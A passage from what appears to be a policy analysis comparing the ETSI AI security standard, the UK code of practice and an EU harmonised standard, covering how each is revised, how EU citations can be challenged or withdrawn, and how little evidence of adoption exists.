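| Revision | New edition after public comments | ETSI revises its text and the UK code follows | New version, then another assessment and citation |
| Evidence of adoption | Later European texts use different terms | Irish guidance refers to it; no count of companies | None possible yet |

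The European text will be the hardest to correct after publication. If a Member State or the European Parliament thinks a cited standard falls short of the law, it can lodge a formal objection. The Commission can then keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Withdrawal would remove the presumption of compliance, so providers who had relied on a faulty leakage test would have to prove compliance another way until a new version was ready. The EU can therefore stop a bad rule from lingering as WEP did, but providers have a reason to resist any correction.

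There is little evidence of adoption for any of the three. Nobody seems to have counted the companies that follow ETSI's standard, which is only a year old. Device makers' slow response to the British code suggests that adoption will be modest. A harmonised standard should spread faster because it offers a legal advantage, but the one on quality management has had that status for less than two months.

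ETSI's AI standard requires developers to publish a policy for reporting security flaws. Copper Horse already counts such policies among device makers each year, and someone could start a similar count for AI developers now at little cost. It wouldn't measure security, but it would at least show whether companies had begun to follow the standard before a law or a customer made them.
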